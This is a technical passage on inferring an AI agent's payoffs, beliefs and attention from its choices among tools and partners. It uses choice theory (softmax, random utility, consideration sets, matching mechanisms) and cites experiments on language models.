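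| Selection rule | T2/T3 split without T1 | Runs needed to tell it from 75/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75/25 | – |
| Softmax with 15% random lapses | 78/22 | about 1,300 |
| Highest payoff after adding normal noise | 71/29 | about 770 |
| Probability proportional to payoff | 75/25 | no number is enough |

The run counts assume a two-sided test of whether T2's share is 75 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the rival rule is true. For the lapses, this gives

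$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{0.783 \times 0.217}}{0.783 - 0.75}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}300.$$

The calculation treats the frequencies on the full menu as exact. An observer who also has to estimate them needs roughly 4,500 runs on each menu, because the agent picks T2 or T3 in only 40 per cent of the runs on the full menu.

R. Duncan Luce made a similar calculation when he introduced his axiom. He estimated that comparing choices from a pair of options with choices from a triple would take thousands of observations, according to Seshadri and Ugander (2020) in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*. Collecting that many observations would be hard with a person but feasible with a software agent.

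Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, the number of observations needed to test the fixed ratio across a set of menus grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sum of the menus' sizes. For all possible menus, this sum is 5,110 with ten tools and about 10.5 million with twenty, so the minimum number of observations grows about 45-fold. If the test covers only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of tools. The ratio could still change on a menu that the agent never faces.

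The rule in the last row of the table makes the probability of choosing a tool proportional to its payoff. Like softmax, it keeps the ratio between any two tools' probabilities fixed when other tools are removed, so the two rules predict the same choice probabilities on every menu made from these tools. But they imply opposite answers about whether the agent gains or loses when the reseller, an even mix of T1 and T3, replaces T2. The developer cannot settle that question by removing tools, however many runs they pay for.

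### If the split is 50/50

Now suppose the developer runs the test and the split without T1 really is 50/50. Lapses cannot explain it, because raising the lapse rate moves the predicted split towards 85/15. At least one of the other assumptions must be wrong:

- *Independent noise.* T1 and T3 may be near-duplicates, such as two versions of one service. Whatever draws the agent to T1 on a given run then usually draws it to T3 as well, and T3 inherits most of T1's picks. Here T3 gained 40 percentage points and T2 gained only 20.
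- *The same precision on both menus.* An even split would require β to fall to zero on the short menu. This seems unlikely. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool less reliably from longer lists, so removing a tool should sharpen the choice if anything.
- *The same payoffs on both menus.* T1 may have made T2 look good by comparison. People show effects of this kind, for instance when an inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive.
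- *No effect of the list itself.* Removing T1 moves other tools up. If T3 now comes first more often than T2, position could explain the change.
- *Comparable runs.* T1 may have been missing mostly on requests for which T3 was the better tool. A developer who removes T1 at random can rule this out, but an observer of ordinary logs can't.

Near-duplicates are the classic problem for the softmax rule. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in a review of Luce's book, and economists call it the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a marketplace lists T2 a second time under another vendor's name. The softmax rule gives the copy the same weight as the original, so the weights 6, 3 and 1 become 6, 3, 3 and 1. T1's share falls from 60 to 46 per cent, and the two T2 listings together also get 46 per cent. An agent that recognised the copy would more plausibly keep picking T1 in 60 per cent of runs and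 split T2's old 30 per cent between the two listings.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of this kind on an AI decision model called Jev. Jev had to choose the right label for customer requests, and the experimenters added one label to the menu. On one set of banking requests, adding an unrelated or merely similar label changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, and adding a paraphrase of an existing label changed it in 15 per cent. For closely contested requests, the figures were 14 to 16 per cent and 31 per cent. A label similar to the wrong answer drew probability from that answer, as one would expect from substitutes. The effect was no smaller when the experimenters gave the options neutral names and moved the wording into the descriptions, so the names alone did not cause it.

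These were labels, not tools, but the result makes substitution a good first explanation to test for the 50/50 split. The developer could test it by removing T3 instead of T1. Softmax predicts that two thirds of T3's picks would go to T1, but if the two tools are close substitutes, the share should be higher.

### Payoffs drawn afresh on every run

*Random utility* theory allows for near-duplicates. Under this theory, the agent draws new payoffs from a fixed distribution before each run and then picks the option with the highest payoff. Softmax and the rule with normal noise are special cases. Economists usually apply the theory to a population of people with different tastes, but Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, notes that it can equally describe a single agent whose preference varies at random.

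The agent's pick on each run depends only on how it ranks the available tools. Its 50/50 split between T2 and T3 without T1 can be explained if it ranks T1 first, T3 second and T2 last in 40 per cent of runs, and T1 first, T2 second and T3 last in another 20 per cent. It ranks T2 first in 30 per cent of runs and T3 first in the other 10 per cent. Removing T1 then raises T3's share from 10 to 50 per cent and T2's from 30 to 50 per cent.

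Random utility theory still rules out some patterns. Removing T1 raises T2's share by the probability that the agent ranks T1 first and T2 second, which can't be negative. If T2's share fell from 30 to 25 per cent after T1 was removed, the theory would be wrong. The condition that adding an option never makes another option more popular is called *regularity*.

Regularity is the simplest of the *Block–Marschak conditions*, which cover every option x and every menu A that contains it:

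$$\sum_{B \supseteq A} (-1)^{|B \setminus A|}\, P_B(x) \;\geq\; 0.$$

Here P_B(x) is how often the agent picks x from menu B, and the sum covers A and every larger menu that contains it. The sign is plus if B has an even number of extra options and minus if it has an odd number. With four tools, the condition for T1 on the menu of T1 and T2 is

$$P_{12}(T1) - P_{123}(T1) - P_{124}(T1) + P_{1234}(T1) \geq 0.$$

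The left-hand side is the probability that the agent prefers T1 to T2 but prefers both T3 and T4 to T1. Suppose the four frequencies, in order, are 60, 50, 45 and 30 per cent. Regularity holds, since T1's share never rises as the menu grows. But 60 − 50 − 45 + 30 is −5, and a probability cannot be negative, so no distribution of rankings produces these picks. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility implies all these conditions, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that any frequencies that satisfy them fit some distribution of rankings (McClellon, 2015, *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*).

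An agent can meet every condition without ranking its options. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) works out when this can happen. For example, an agent might pick A over B, B over C, C over A, and A from the full menu in half its runs. In the other half, it reverses all three pairwise picks and takes B from the full menu. Neither set of choices fits a ranking. Over many runs, every pair splits 50/50, and A and B each get half the picks from the full menu. An agent that ranks A, C, B in half its runs and B, C, A in the other half would produce the same frequencies.

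### Four options and two sets of rankings

If the observer accepts random utility and there are only three options, the frequencies from all menus determine how often the agent has each ranking. With four options they often don't. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave this example in 1998, here with tools as the options:

| | Ranking in half the runs | Ranking in the other half |
|---|---|---|
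| First agent | T1, T2, T3, T4 | T2, T1, T4, T3 |
| Second agent | T1, T2, T4, T3 | T2, T1, T3, T4 |

If T1 and T2 are both on the menu, each agent picks each of them half the time. If only one of them is on the menu, both agents always pick it. If the menu contains only T3 and T4, each agent picks each half the time. The two agents therefore behave identically on all eleven menus with two or more tools, although they have no ranking in common.

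The two agents differ in how their ordering of T1 and T2 is paired with their ordering of T3 and T4. If T1 and T2 both fail in the middle of a run and each agent keeps its ranking, the first agent moves from T1 to T3, and the second moves from T1 to T4. To pair T1 with the right backup, an operator would need to know which agent it has. Turansick (2021) explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* that the frequencies reveal how often T1 beats T2 and how often T3 beats T4, but not necessarily how often the two occur together.

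Turansick also proves that this ambiguity arises whenever four or more options follow the softmax formula exactly. An observer who assumes independent noise still infers the same softmax payoffs. But the same frequencies fit other distributions of rankings, in which the noise is not independent, so the observer can't tell where the randomness comes from even if the ratio test holds perfectly. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, show that any two distributions that produce the same frequencies differ by a series of swaps like the one in Fishburn's example, where two rankings exchange their lower parts.

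*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reviews some of the ways economists have found to restore a unique answer. One is to assume that the possible preferences fall into a suitable order. Another is to offer choices between lotteries and assume that the agent always maximises its average payoff. Lin shows that, in some models, it can also help to know what an agent would choose from several menus under the same draw of preferences. For an AI agent, a developer could ask for a first choice and a fallback in the same run. This gives the missing information if the agent's ranking doesn't change between the two answers and the first answer doesn't influence the second.

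### Choosing the agent's environment

Besides removing tools, a developer can change where the agent's actions lead. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an experimenter who does this by placing the agent in a series of environments. If the agent acts optimally, the right series determines its payoffs, except for their zero point and unit, which no experiment can fix.

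The procedure for an experimenter with complete freedom has two stages. The experimenter first offers direct choices between outcomes and finds the best and worst by elimination. The experimenter then offers every other outcome against a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent switches its choice. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes divided by the acceptable error.

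For tools, the gamble could be a router that forwards each call to T1 or T3 with stated probabilities. Set T1's payoff to 1 and T3's to 0, and suppose T2's is 0.61. If the router sends half its calls to T1, its expected payoff is 0.5, so the agent picks T2. The agent picks the router when T1's share is 75 or 62.5 per cent, but picks T2 when it is 56.25 per cent. These four choices show that T2's payoff is between about 0.56 and 0.63, and ten would narrow the range to about a thousandth.

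This can settle the question about the reseller that removing tools left open. On the same scale, T2's payoff is 0.61 if the original frequencies came from a softmax rule, and 0.4 if the probability of choosing a tool is proportional to its payoff. Given a choice between T2 and a router with even odds, the agent should favour T2 under the softmax rule and the router under the proportional rule. The comparison assumes that the agent understands the odds and values the router at its average payoff.

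Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In their simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best single-maze method misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. Their alternative picks each new maze to maximize how many of the remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to rule out.

The two-stage method requires an agent that behaves optimally. If the agent always picked the worst option, the experimenter would still identify T3 as the best tool and T1 as the worst, and put T2 at 0.39, with no inconsistency to reveal the error. An agent that gains nothing from any tool can also behave as if it had any set of payoffs, a case that Amin and Singh explicitly set aside. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing more environments may not help when the agent's rationality is unknown.

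Occasional mistakes are less serious, although one wrong answer early in the search would make the rest of it unreliable. If the agent picks the better option more often than not, the developer can offer each choice several times and go by the majority. Near the switching point, this takes many repeats.

### Menus that depend on the agent's payoffs

Comparing menus makes sense only if the runs with each menu are otherwise alike. Li and colleagues ensured this by assigning the menus themselves, with two, three or five tools and between 400 and 4,000 trials per task and model. In ordinary use, a search component builds the menu from the request, and the request may also affect what the agent gains from each tool.

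Wang (2026), a different Wang from the partner-choice study, gives an example in the economics paper *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*. Half of a delivery platform's customers prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. A new luxury sushi restaurant joins, and nobody orders from it. The platform shows it to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers and 10 per cent of the pizza lovers. In the log, the old sushi restaurant gets 10 per cent of orders when the new one is not shown and 90 per cent when it is. The new restaurant changed nobody's order, because the platform had mostly shown it to people who were going to order sushi anyway. An analyst who saw only the log might wrongly conclude that it was a decoy that drew customers to the old one.

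Wang proves that rational choosers could produce any log in this way. The proof supposes that, for each menu, everyone who picked a given option happened to rank it first. This construction always works, so regularity and the other Block–Marschak conditions cannot test whether the choosers are rational. Tomlinson and colleagues had already shown that a mixture of softmax choosers could produce any choice frequencies if the menus depend on who is choosing.

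When the data come from a single agent, each run plays the role of a customer. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the observed frequencies are reliable if either the menus or the preferences do not depend on the chooser. A menu built to suit the agent is therefore unlikely to mislead an observer who compares its runs on exactly the same request, with the same payoffs each time. Pooling different requests can mislead the observer. Suppose T1 covers only Europe, so the search component leaves it out when users ask about Asian cities, and T3 is particularly good for Asia. The agent will pick T3 more often when T1 is absent because T3 suits those requests, not because T1 is missing.

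### What bounds remain

Even when the menus may depend on the payoffs, the log puts bounds on what the agent would do if every run had the same menu. Wang calculates these bounds from how often each menu appeared, a figure analysts usually discard. Suppose T1 was on the menu in half of all runs. The picks split 60/30/10 with the full menu and 50/50 without T1. The observer wants to know how often the agent would pick T2 if only T2 and T3 were available on every run.

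The agent picked T2 from the full menu in 15 per cent of all runs and from the short menu in another 25 per cent, so it preferred T2 to T3 in at least 40 per cent of runs. It picked T3 when T2 was available in 30 per cent of runs (5 plus 25), so it preferred T2 to T3 in at most 70 per cent. In the remaining 30 per cent, it picked T1, which doesn't show whether it preferred T2 or T3. Since the share could be above or below half, the observer can't tell which of the two the agent prefers more often.

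The 50/50 split also no longer refutes softmax. A softmax agent might pick T1, T2 and T3 in 60, 26 and 14 per cent of runs on randomly assigned full menus, and keep the same ratio between T2 and T3 when T1 is removed. It could still have produced this log if its menus depended on its payoffs in the right way.

The bounds are sometimes much tighter. In the restaurant example, they show that exactly half the customers would choose the old sushi restaurant over the pizzeria, and that between 45 and 50 per cent would choose it if the new restaurant were also available. So the new restaurant cannot have attracted anyone to the old one.

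With more assumptions, Wang can replace the bounds with exact answers. The observer needs at least as many groups of choosers, each with different preferences, as there are options on the menu. The same rule must assign menus in every group, and a chooser's preferences may affect the probability of a menu only through the option the chooser would pick from it. An operator whose agents serve three kinds of customer through one search component might come close to meeting these conditions. But search components usually match tools to the text of a request, so two requests that lead to the same pick may not have the same chance of producing the same menu.

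The observer can also model how each menu was produced. If it knows how likely each request was to produce each menu, it can give more weight to the unlikely combinations, so that the log looks as if the menus had been assigned at random. Tomlinson and colleagues did this with hotel bookings. In the unweighted data, price seemed more important than it was, because many users saw only hotels that already suited them and then took the cheapest.

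### Agents that search for their own tools

The same thing can happen when an agent builds its own menu. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) mentions systems such as MCP-Zero, in which the agent finds tools as part of its task. Suppose an agent cares a great deal about speed, so it searches for "fast translation service". All five results are fast, and the agent picks the cheapest. An observer who looks only at the final menu will conclude that the agent cares about price and hardly at all about speed, because the agent's query had already left little variation in speed.

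Some systems shape the menu less visibly. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each tool contributes to the likelihood of the system's recorded outputs, then keeps the highest-scoring tools as the menu for that task. If the agent's own model does the scoring, the factors that drive its choices may also have determined which tools are on the menu.

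Showing every tool on every run would make the menu independent of the agent's payoffs, but an agent that normally sees five tools may follow a different selection rule when it sees five thousand. A full list contains more text and more plausible wrong choices. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) reports that changing the visible menu can substantially change how often an agent completes its task, even with the same model and underlying tools.

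It seems better to let the agent search and then randomise the results. The software could remove each result with a known probability before the agent sees the list. The observer could then compare runs with the same request, query and original results, where chance decided which tools were missing. This shows how the agent chooses among the tools it finds, but not among tools its queries never bring up. To learn about those, the developer has to add them to the results at random too. The log has to record both the original list and the altered one.

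## Beliefs, shortlists and the partner's consent as further unknowns

Agents usually use a tool or partner to achieve some further goal, so its payoff depends on how much it helps. An observer could therefore know an agent's selection rule, recover its payoffs for every tool, and still not know what the agent is trying to achieve.

Suppose two agents book hotel rooms. One wants its user to pay as little as possible, and the other as much as possible. Each can search either of two databases that list the same rooms, one of which answers 90 per cent of queries and the other 50 per cent. Both agents pick the more reliable database, because neither can find the room it wants without an answer. If a successful search is worth v to an agent, the expected payoffs are 0.9v and 0.5v, so the more reliable database has the higher payoff for any positive v.

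An agent's pick is informative about its goals only if the options differ in which goals they serve. If the choice were between a site that lists only hostels and one that lists only five-star hotels, the two agents would pick differently. When an agent has mixed goals, its picks can narrow down the weight it gives each one. Suppose an agent puts weight w on finding a cheap room and 1 − w on finding a comfortable one. A budget site finds a cheap room 80 per cent of the time and a comfortable one 30 per cent, while a premium site finds them 40 and 70 per cent of the time. The budget site is then worth 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) and the premium site 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w), so an agent that maximises its expected payoff picks the budget site only if w is at least one half. Its choice between the two databases puts no limit on w.

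Much routine tool use resembles the choice between databases. Almost any agent benefits from a fast search engine or a competent partner, whatever its goals. An auditor worried about an agent's goals would probably learn more from a few choices between tools that serve different people than from thousands of these routine ones.

### What a success is worth and how likely it seems

The two hotel agents knew how reliable the databases were, but an agent usually has to act on its beliefs about reliability. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to a tool succeeding, and let v be the value of a success to the agent. The agent then acts on the expected payoff q × v. This payoff is 0.4 if the agent values a success at 0.8 and expects it half the time, and also if it values a success at 0.4 and is certain of it. Varying the menu cannot distinguish these two cases as long as the agent's beliefs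 stay the same.

Two agents with different beliefs and payoffs can make identical choices until they learn something new. Suppose one agent expects a tool to succeed half the time and values success at 0.80, while another is certain the tool will succeed and values success at 0.40. If failure is worth nothing to either, both expect a payoff of 0.40. When the vendor shows that the tool works 90 per cent of the time, the first agent's expected payoff rises to 0.72 and the second's falls to 0.36. The same news could therefore lead the first agent to choose the tool and the second to reject it.

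In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) examines how much an observer can recover when an agent's precision, beliefs and values are all unknown. The agent applies the softmax rule to expected payoffs. (Helzner writes α for the precision we call β, and uses β for the numbers that turn an option's description into beliefs.) An observer can recover only the product of precision and payoff gaps from softmax choices, so Helzner sets the worst outcome's value to 0 and the best outcome's to 1, and measures precision on that scale.

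Helzner simulated 50 agents with known settings and then tried to recover the settings from their choices. The estimates of precision had little bias on average, and their 90 per cent intervals contained the true value for 45 of the 50 agents. The estimates of beliefs and values were much worse, with wide intervals, because a change in beliefs can largely offset a change in values and leave the expected payoffs almost unchanged. Precision may not always be estimated this well, because beliefs that spread the expected payoffs further apart can look like higher precision. Helzner's estimates avoided this problem partly because of the tasks and the starting assumptions about likely values.

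The observer can offer choices with stated odds, like the router in the previous section that forwards calls to T1 or T3 with known probabilities. If the agent accepts the odds, the observer no longer has to guess its beliefs. Helzner proves that a large and varied enough set of gambles identifies both the precision and the values. With three possible outcomes, the set must include at least three gambles.

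In realistic samples, however, the remedy hardly helped. In 100 simulations, Helzner compared 50 ordinary choices with a mix of 25 ordinary choices and 25 gambles with stated odds. The mix narrowed the intervals for the values by about 0.8 per cent and did not measurably reduce the errors. It did not improve the estimates of precision either, whereas doubling the ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut their error by 27 per cent. Helzner had not designed the gambles to measure values as efficiently as possible, so better ones might help more. A developer could also collect thousands of such choices from a software agent, so the result seems less discouraging for AI agents than for people.

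Helzner also tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation and which of several urn gambles to take, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. A higher temperature should lower the estimated precision. The table gives the estimated change in precision per unit of temperature, with 90 per cent intervals.

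| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

Precision fell for GPT-4o in both tasks. The results for Claude are inconclusive and don't rule out an effect. In the insurance task, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 36 or more, and the change measured for GPT-4o was smaller than that.

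More data of this kind would not have revealed the models' beliefs. Helzner's description of beliefs had 64 free parameters for the claims and 96 for the gambles, but the 30 items in each task supplied only 29 independent comparisons. The method also can't distinguish an agent that dislikes unknown odds from one that is merely pessimistic about them.

### Asking the agent what it believes

An observer could also ask the agent for its beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model read a patient's details and reported the probability of a disease. Separately, it chose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then assumed the softmax rule and estimated the penalties the model seemed to assign to a missed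 disease, a false alarm and a deferral. As with payoffs, only the ratios between these penalties are identified.

The estimates depend on whether the agent acts on the probability it reports. Suppose it never defers and minimises its expected loss. It then diagnoses the disease when the probability of disease times the loss from a miss exceeds the probability of health times the loss from a false alarm. If it starts to diagnose at a reported probability of 20 per cent, and acts on that figure, a miss must be four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it reports 20 per cent while acting on a belief of 33 per cent, a miss is only about twice as bad.

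Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their estimates were to such errors. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent, and asking for the probabilities another way gave similar costs. These checks suggest that noise had little effect on the estimates, but they would not detect a gap between reported and actual beliefs that persisted however the researchers asked.

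The estimated costs, combined with the reported probabilities, matched 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The models' own accounts of the costs they would use matched only 24 to 60 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the researchers had fitted the estimated costs to these same decisions.

The most worrying result is that models given the true probabilities acted as if deferring had become worse compared with making a mistake. If beliefs and payoffs were separate, the probabilities should have corrected the beliefs and left the payoffs alone. Predictions of how much each model's decisions would improve if only its beliefs changed had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the predictions also let the payoffs change, the correlation rose to 0.75. An experimenter who states the odds in order to measure a model's payoffs may therefore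 change those payoffs.

Another approach is to assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Bellot and colleagues did so for the medical AI described earlier, and also calculated how far weaker assumptions widen the limits on the advantage that it expects from one treatment over the other:

| What the observer assumes | Limits on the expected advantage |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, and the AI wants the outcome the observer measures | −0.4 to 0.8 |
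| Beliefs about the probability of any event are off by at most 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when the observer's measure shows good health | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| No link between the AI's measure and the observer's | −1 to 1 |

The last row covers the whole scale, so the observer has learned nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour also rules out no decision when the AI knows its environment has changed but the observer can't tell what change the AI believes has occurred.

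### Options the agent never considered

An agent that never picks a tool may place a low value on it or may never have considered it. A search component can leave the tool out of the prompt, or the agent may consider only a few entries on a long menu. Economists call the options that a chooser considers its *consideration set*.

Limited attention can reverse the apparent ranking of T1, T2 and T3. Suppose two agents always choose the best tool they notice, and whether they notice one tool does not depend on whether they notice another.

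| | Ranking, best first | Notices T1 | Notices T2 | Notices T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | T1, T2, T3 | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Agent 2 | T3, T2, T1 | 100% | 33⅓% | 10% |

Agent 2 takes T3 whenever it notices that tool, which happens in 10 per cent of runs. It takes T2 in a third of the other runs, or 30 per cent of the total, and falls back on T1 in the remaining 60 per cent. Agent 1 ranks the tools in the opposite order but picks T1, T2 and T3 at the same rates as Agent 2.

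If T1 is removed from the menu, Agent 1 picks T2 in 75 per cent of runs and T3 in 25 per cent. Agent 2 notices neither tool in 60 per cent of runs. If it can answer the user without calling a tool, it does so in those runs, and the observer can tell the two agents apart. But if Agent 2 has to call a tool and keeps looking until it notices one, its picks also split 75/25. Softmax predicts the same split, so this test would wrongly appear to confirm softmax.

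An observer can therefore learn more if the agent is able to choose nothing. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, show that an observer who sees choices from every possible menu, with a default option always available, can work out how often people consider each set of options, provided the observer knows the general form of the rule that directs people's attention. If some people also consider the whole menu, their choices reveal preferences as well as they would under random utility theory with full attention.

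The paper reports a test of this in which 2,135 people made 12,297 choices between options that took low, medium or high effort to understand. Random utility alone did not explain the combined results, but a model in which effort changed people's attention and not their preferences did. By that model's estimates, about 24 per cent of people may have missed their best option when the effort was high, compared with 4 per cent when it was low. A developer could run a similar experiment by making tool descriptions longer or harder to read without changing the tools.

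Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, ask what an observer can conclude without knowing the form of the attention rule. They consider two assumptions:

- *Stable preferences.* The agent has each possible ranking equally often on every menu. For example, if it ranks T1 first in half its runs on one menu, it does so on all menus.
- *Monotone attention.* When the menu grows, the agent does not become more likely to consider exactly the same set of options as before.

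Either assumption alone is consistent with any log. If preferences are stable but attention is unrestricted, the agent may notice only one tool on each run, and notice each tool as often as the log shows it being picked. If attention is monotone but preferences can change with the menu, the agent may consider every tool and rank them on each menu in whatever way fits its picks.

Together, the assumptions can conflict with a log. Suppose an agent always picks A from the menus {A, B} and {A, C}, and always picks B from {B, D}. From {A, B, D} it always picks B, from {A, C, D} it always picks C, and from {B, C, D} it sometimes picks D. The contradiction takes three steps:

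1. The agent cannot be picking B from {A, B, D} because it considers only B, or only A and B. It would then do the same at least as often on the smaller menu {A, B}, where it never picks B. So it must be considering D and ranking B above it.
2. The same argument for {A, C, D} shows that it ranks C above D.
3. It can therefore pick D from {B, C, D} only when it considers nothing else. But then it would sometimes consider only D on the menu {B, D} as well, where it never picks D.

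Even when a log satisfies both assumptions, it usually only narrows down the possible preferences. The assumption about attention is plausible for an agent that reads the first few entries of a list in a fixed order. It could fail for a language model, because how the model reads one entry may depend on the others. For example, adding a tool whose description stresses its low price might lead the model to consider only the cheap tools that were already there.

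### When nobody recorded the menu

Ordinary logs often omit the menu, which makes the problem worse. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, Epstein and Patel (2024) show that an observer who knows nothing about the menus can explain almost any choice frequencies. Suppose an agent chooses T1 in 60 per cent of runs, T2 in 30 per cent and T3 in 10 per cent. If menus can contain a single tool, these frequencies reveal nothing about how the agent ranks the tools, because each may have been the only one available whenever it was chosen.

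Partial knowledge of the menus helps. Suppose the observer knows that every menu contained at least two of the three tools and that the agent always took the best one available. The agent then never picked the tool it ranked last. Since it picked T1 in 60 per cent of runs, it ranked T1 last in at most 40 per cent. The same reasoning gives weak limits of 70 per cent for T2 and 90 per cent for T3, but the observer can at least conclude that no tool was ranked last in every run, so the agent's ranking varied between runs.

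The observer can infer more if it knows that most menus were complete. Suppose that, whatever ranking the agent had on a run, there was at least an 80 per cent chance that it saw all three tools. Let f be the share of runs in which it ranked T1 first. It must then have picked T1 in at least 0.8f and at most 0.8f + 0.2 of all runs. It picked T1 in 60 per cent of the logged runs, so f is between 50 and 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, it ranked T3 first in at most 12.5 per cent of runs.

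Epstein and Patel turn assumptions like these into a finite list of linear inequalities, so a computer can check which mixes of rankings fit the log. Saving the menu would be simpler, but it does not help with existing logs.

### Partners that can refuse

A tool normally runs when an agent calls it, and many partner agents accept every request. Others may decline because they are busy or because their operators have told them to turn down certain clients or kinds of work. If a host agent works with partner X in 30 per cent of runs, it may have asked X only in those runs and been accepted each time, or it may have asked X in every run and been accepted in 30 per cent of them. A log of completed partnerships would look the same in both cases, because it reflects the payoffs of both sides.

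With several hosts, each partnership also depends on which other agents are looking for partners. Suppose there are two hosts and two partners, and each can work with only one other agent. Host 1 works with X, and host 2 works with Y. Economists call this arrangement *stable* if no host and partner would both rather work with each other than with the agents they have. If the observer assumes stability, host 1 and Y can't both want to switch to each other, and neither can host 2 and X. Nine of the 16 possible combinations of the four agents' rankings meet these conditions. Host 1 prefers X in six of the nine and Y in the other three. If host 1 had simply picked the partner it liked best, the observer would know that it preferred X.

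Larger markets do not necessarily solve the problem. *Latent Indices in Assortative Matching Models* (William Diamond and Nikhil Agarwal, 2017) studies markets in which each side agrees about who is most attractive on the other, so the best match with the best. An analyst sees only some of the traits that make each side attractive. Diamond and Agarwal prove that one-to-one matches do not identify how attractive each side finds the other's visible traits, but that many-to-one matches do, even in a single large market, if every agent on one side has at least two partners.

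A simple case shows why the second partner matters. Suppose partners care about a host's pay and other things the analyst can't see, while hosts care about a partner's public rating and other hidden traits. All the traits follow normal distributions, and the hidden ones are unrelated to the visible ones. Let a be the correlation between a host's pay and its overall attractiveness, and b the correlation between a partner's rating and its overall attractiveness. In one-to-one matches, the correlation between pay and rating is a × b. If it is 0.4, a could be 0.8 and b 0.5, or the other way round, so the analyst can't tell whether pay matters a lot to partners or ratings matter a lot to hosts.

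If each host takes two partners, those two must be about equally attractive overall. The correlation between their ratings is then b², which is 0.25 if b is 0.5 and 0.64 if b is 0.8. The second partner provides another measurement of that attractiveness, which the analyst can use to separate the two sides.

For AI agents, the more doubtful assumption is probably that all hosts agree on which partners are best. A host with a legal task may want different partners from a host with a programming task. Even if the assumption holds, the method recovers what a whole side of the market finds attractive, not the payoffs of one agent.

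### Liking a partner and expecting a yes

An agent that might hear no may not ask the partner it likes best. Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, build this into a simulated marriage market in which language models play 50 men and 50 women. When an agent meets possible partners, the language model scores how much it likes each one. The agent ignores anyone it does not like more than its current partner or, if it is single, more than a minimum score. It ranks the rest by

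$$\text{improvement in liking} \times \text{estimated chance of acceptance}.$$

Each agent estimates the chance with a separate statistical model, which it fits to the replies it has received. The estimates are deliberately optimistic about people whose replies are hard to predict, so that the agent asks some of them and learns from their answers.

Suppose an agent without a partner has a minimum score of 0.4 and gives X a score of 0.8 and Y a score of 0.6. It puts the chance of acceptance at 20 per cent for X and 90 per cent for Y. Multiplying the amount by which each score exceeds the minimum by the chance of acceptance gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for X and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Y, so the agent asks Y first. An observer who assumed that the agent asks its preferred partner first would wrongly conclude that it prefers Y to X. The request does show that the agent prefers Y to having no partner,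 because it never asks anyone who scores below its minimum.

Fan and colleagues programmed liking and expected acceptance as separate parts and can read the scores, so they can separate the two without inferring either from the matches. The couples' average welfare was almost the same when agents ignored acceptance and asked whomever they liked best (55.92) as when they used the full rule (56.01), so average welfare would hardly reveal which rule the agents were following. An observer with a log of every request and reply could estimate the chances of acceptance much as the agents do, but to infer liking, the observer would still have to assume how the agents combine the two.

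### Lists submitted to a matching mechanism

In some markets, agents have no reason to consider whether a partner will accept them. They submit ranked lists instead of approaching partners one at a time, and a mechanism turns the lists into matches. Under *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, the mechanism sends each host's request to the first partner on its list. Each partner provisionally keeps the best request it has received and rejects the others. Rejected hosts move on to the next partner on their lists, and the process continues until there are no new rejections.

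A host loses nothing by listing its favourite first, because if the favourite rejects it, the next partner on its list will still drop a less attractive host for it. The mechanism is therefore *strategy-proof* for hosts, meaning that no host can get a better partner by submitting a false list. The Boston mechanism, which the city's schools once used, makes every acceptance final. A host that tries a popular partner first and fails may find its second choice already taken, so it may do better to list the second choice first. A list submitted to the Boston mechanism therefore again reflects both which partners the host likes and which it expects to accept it.

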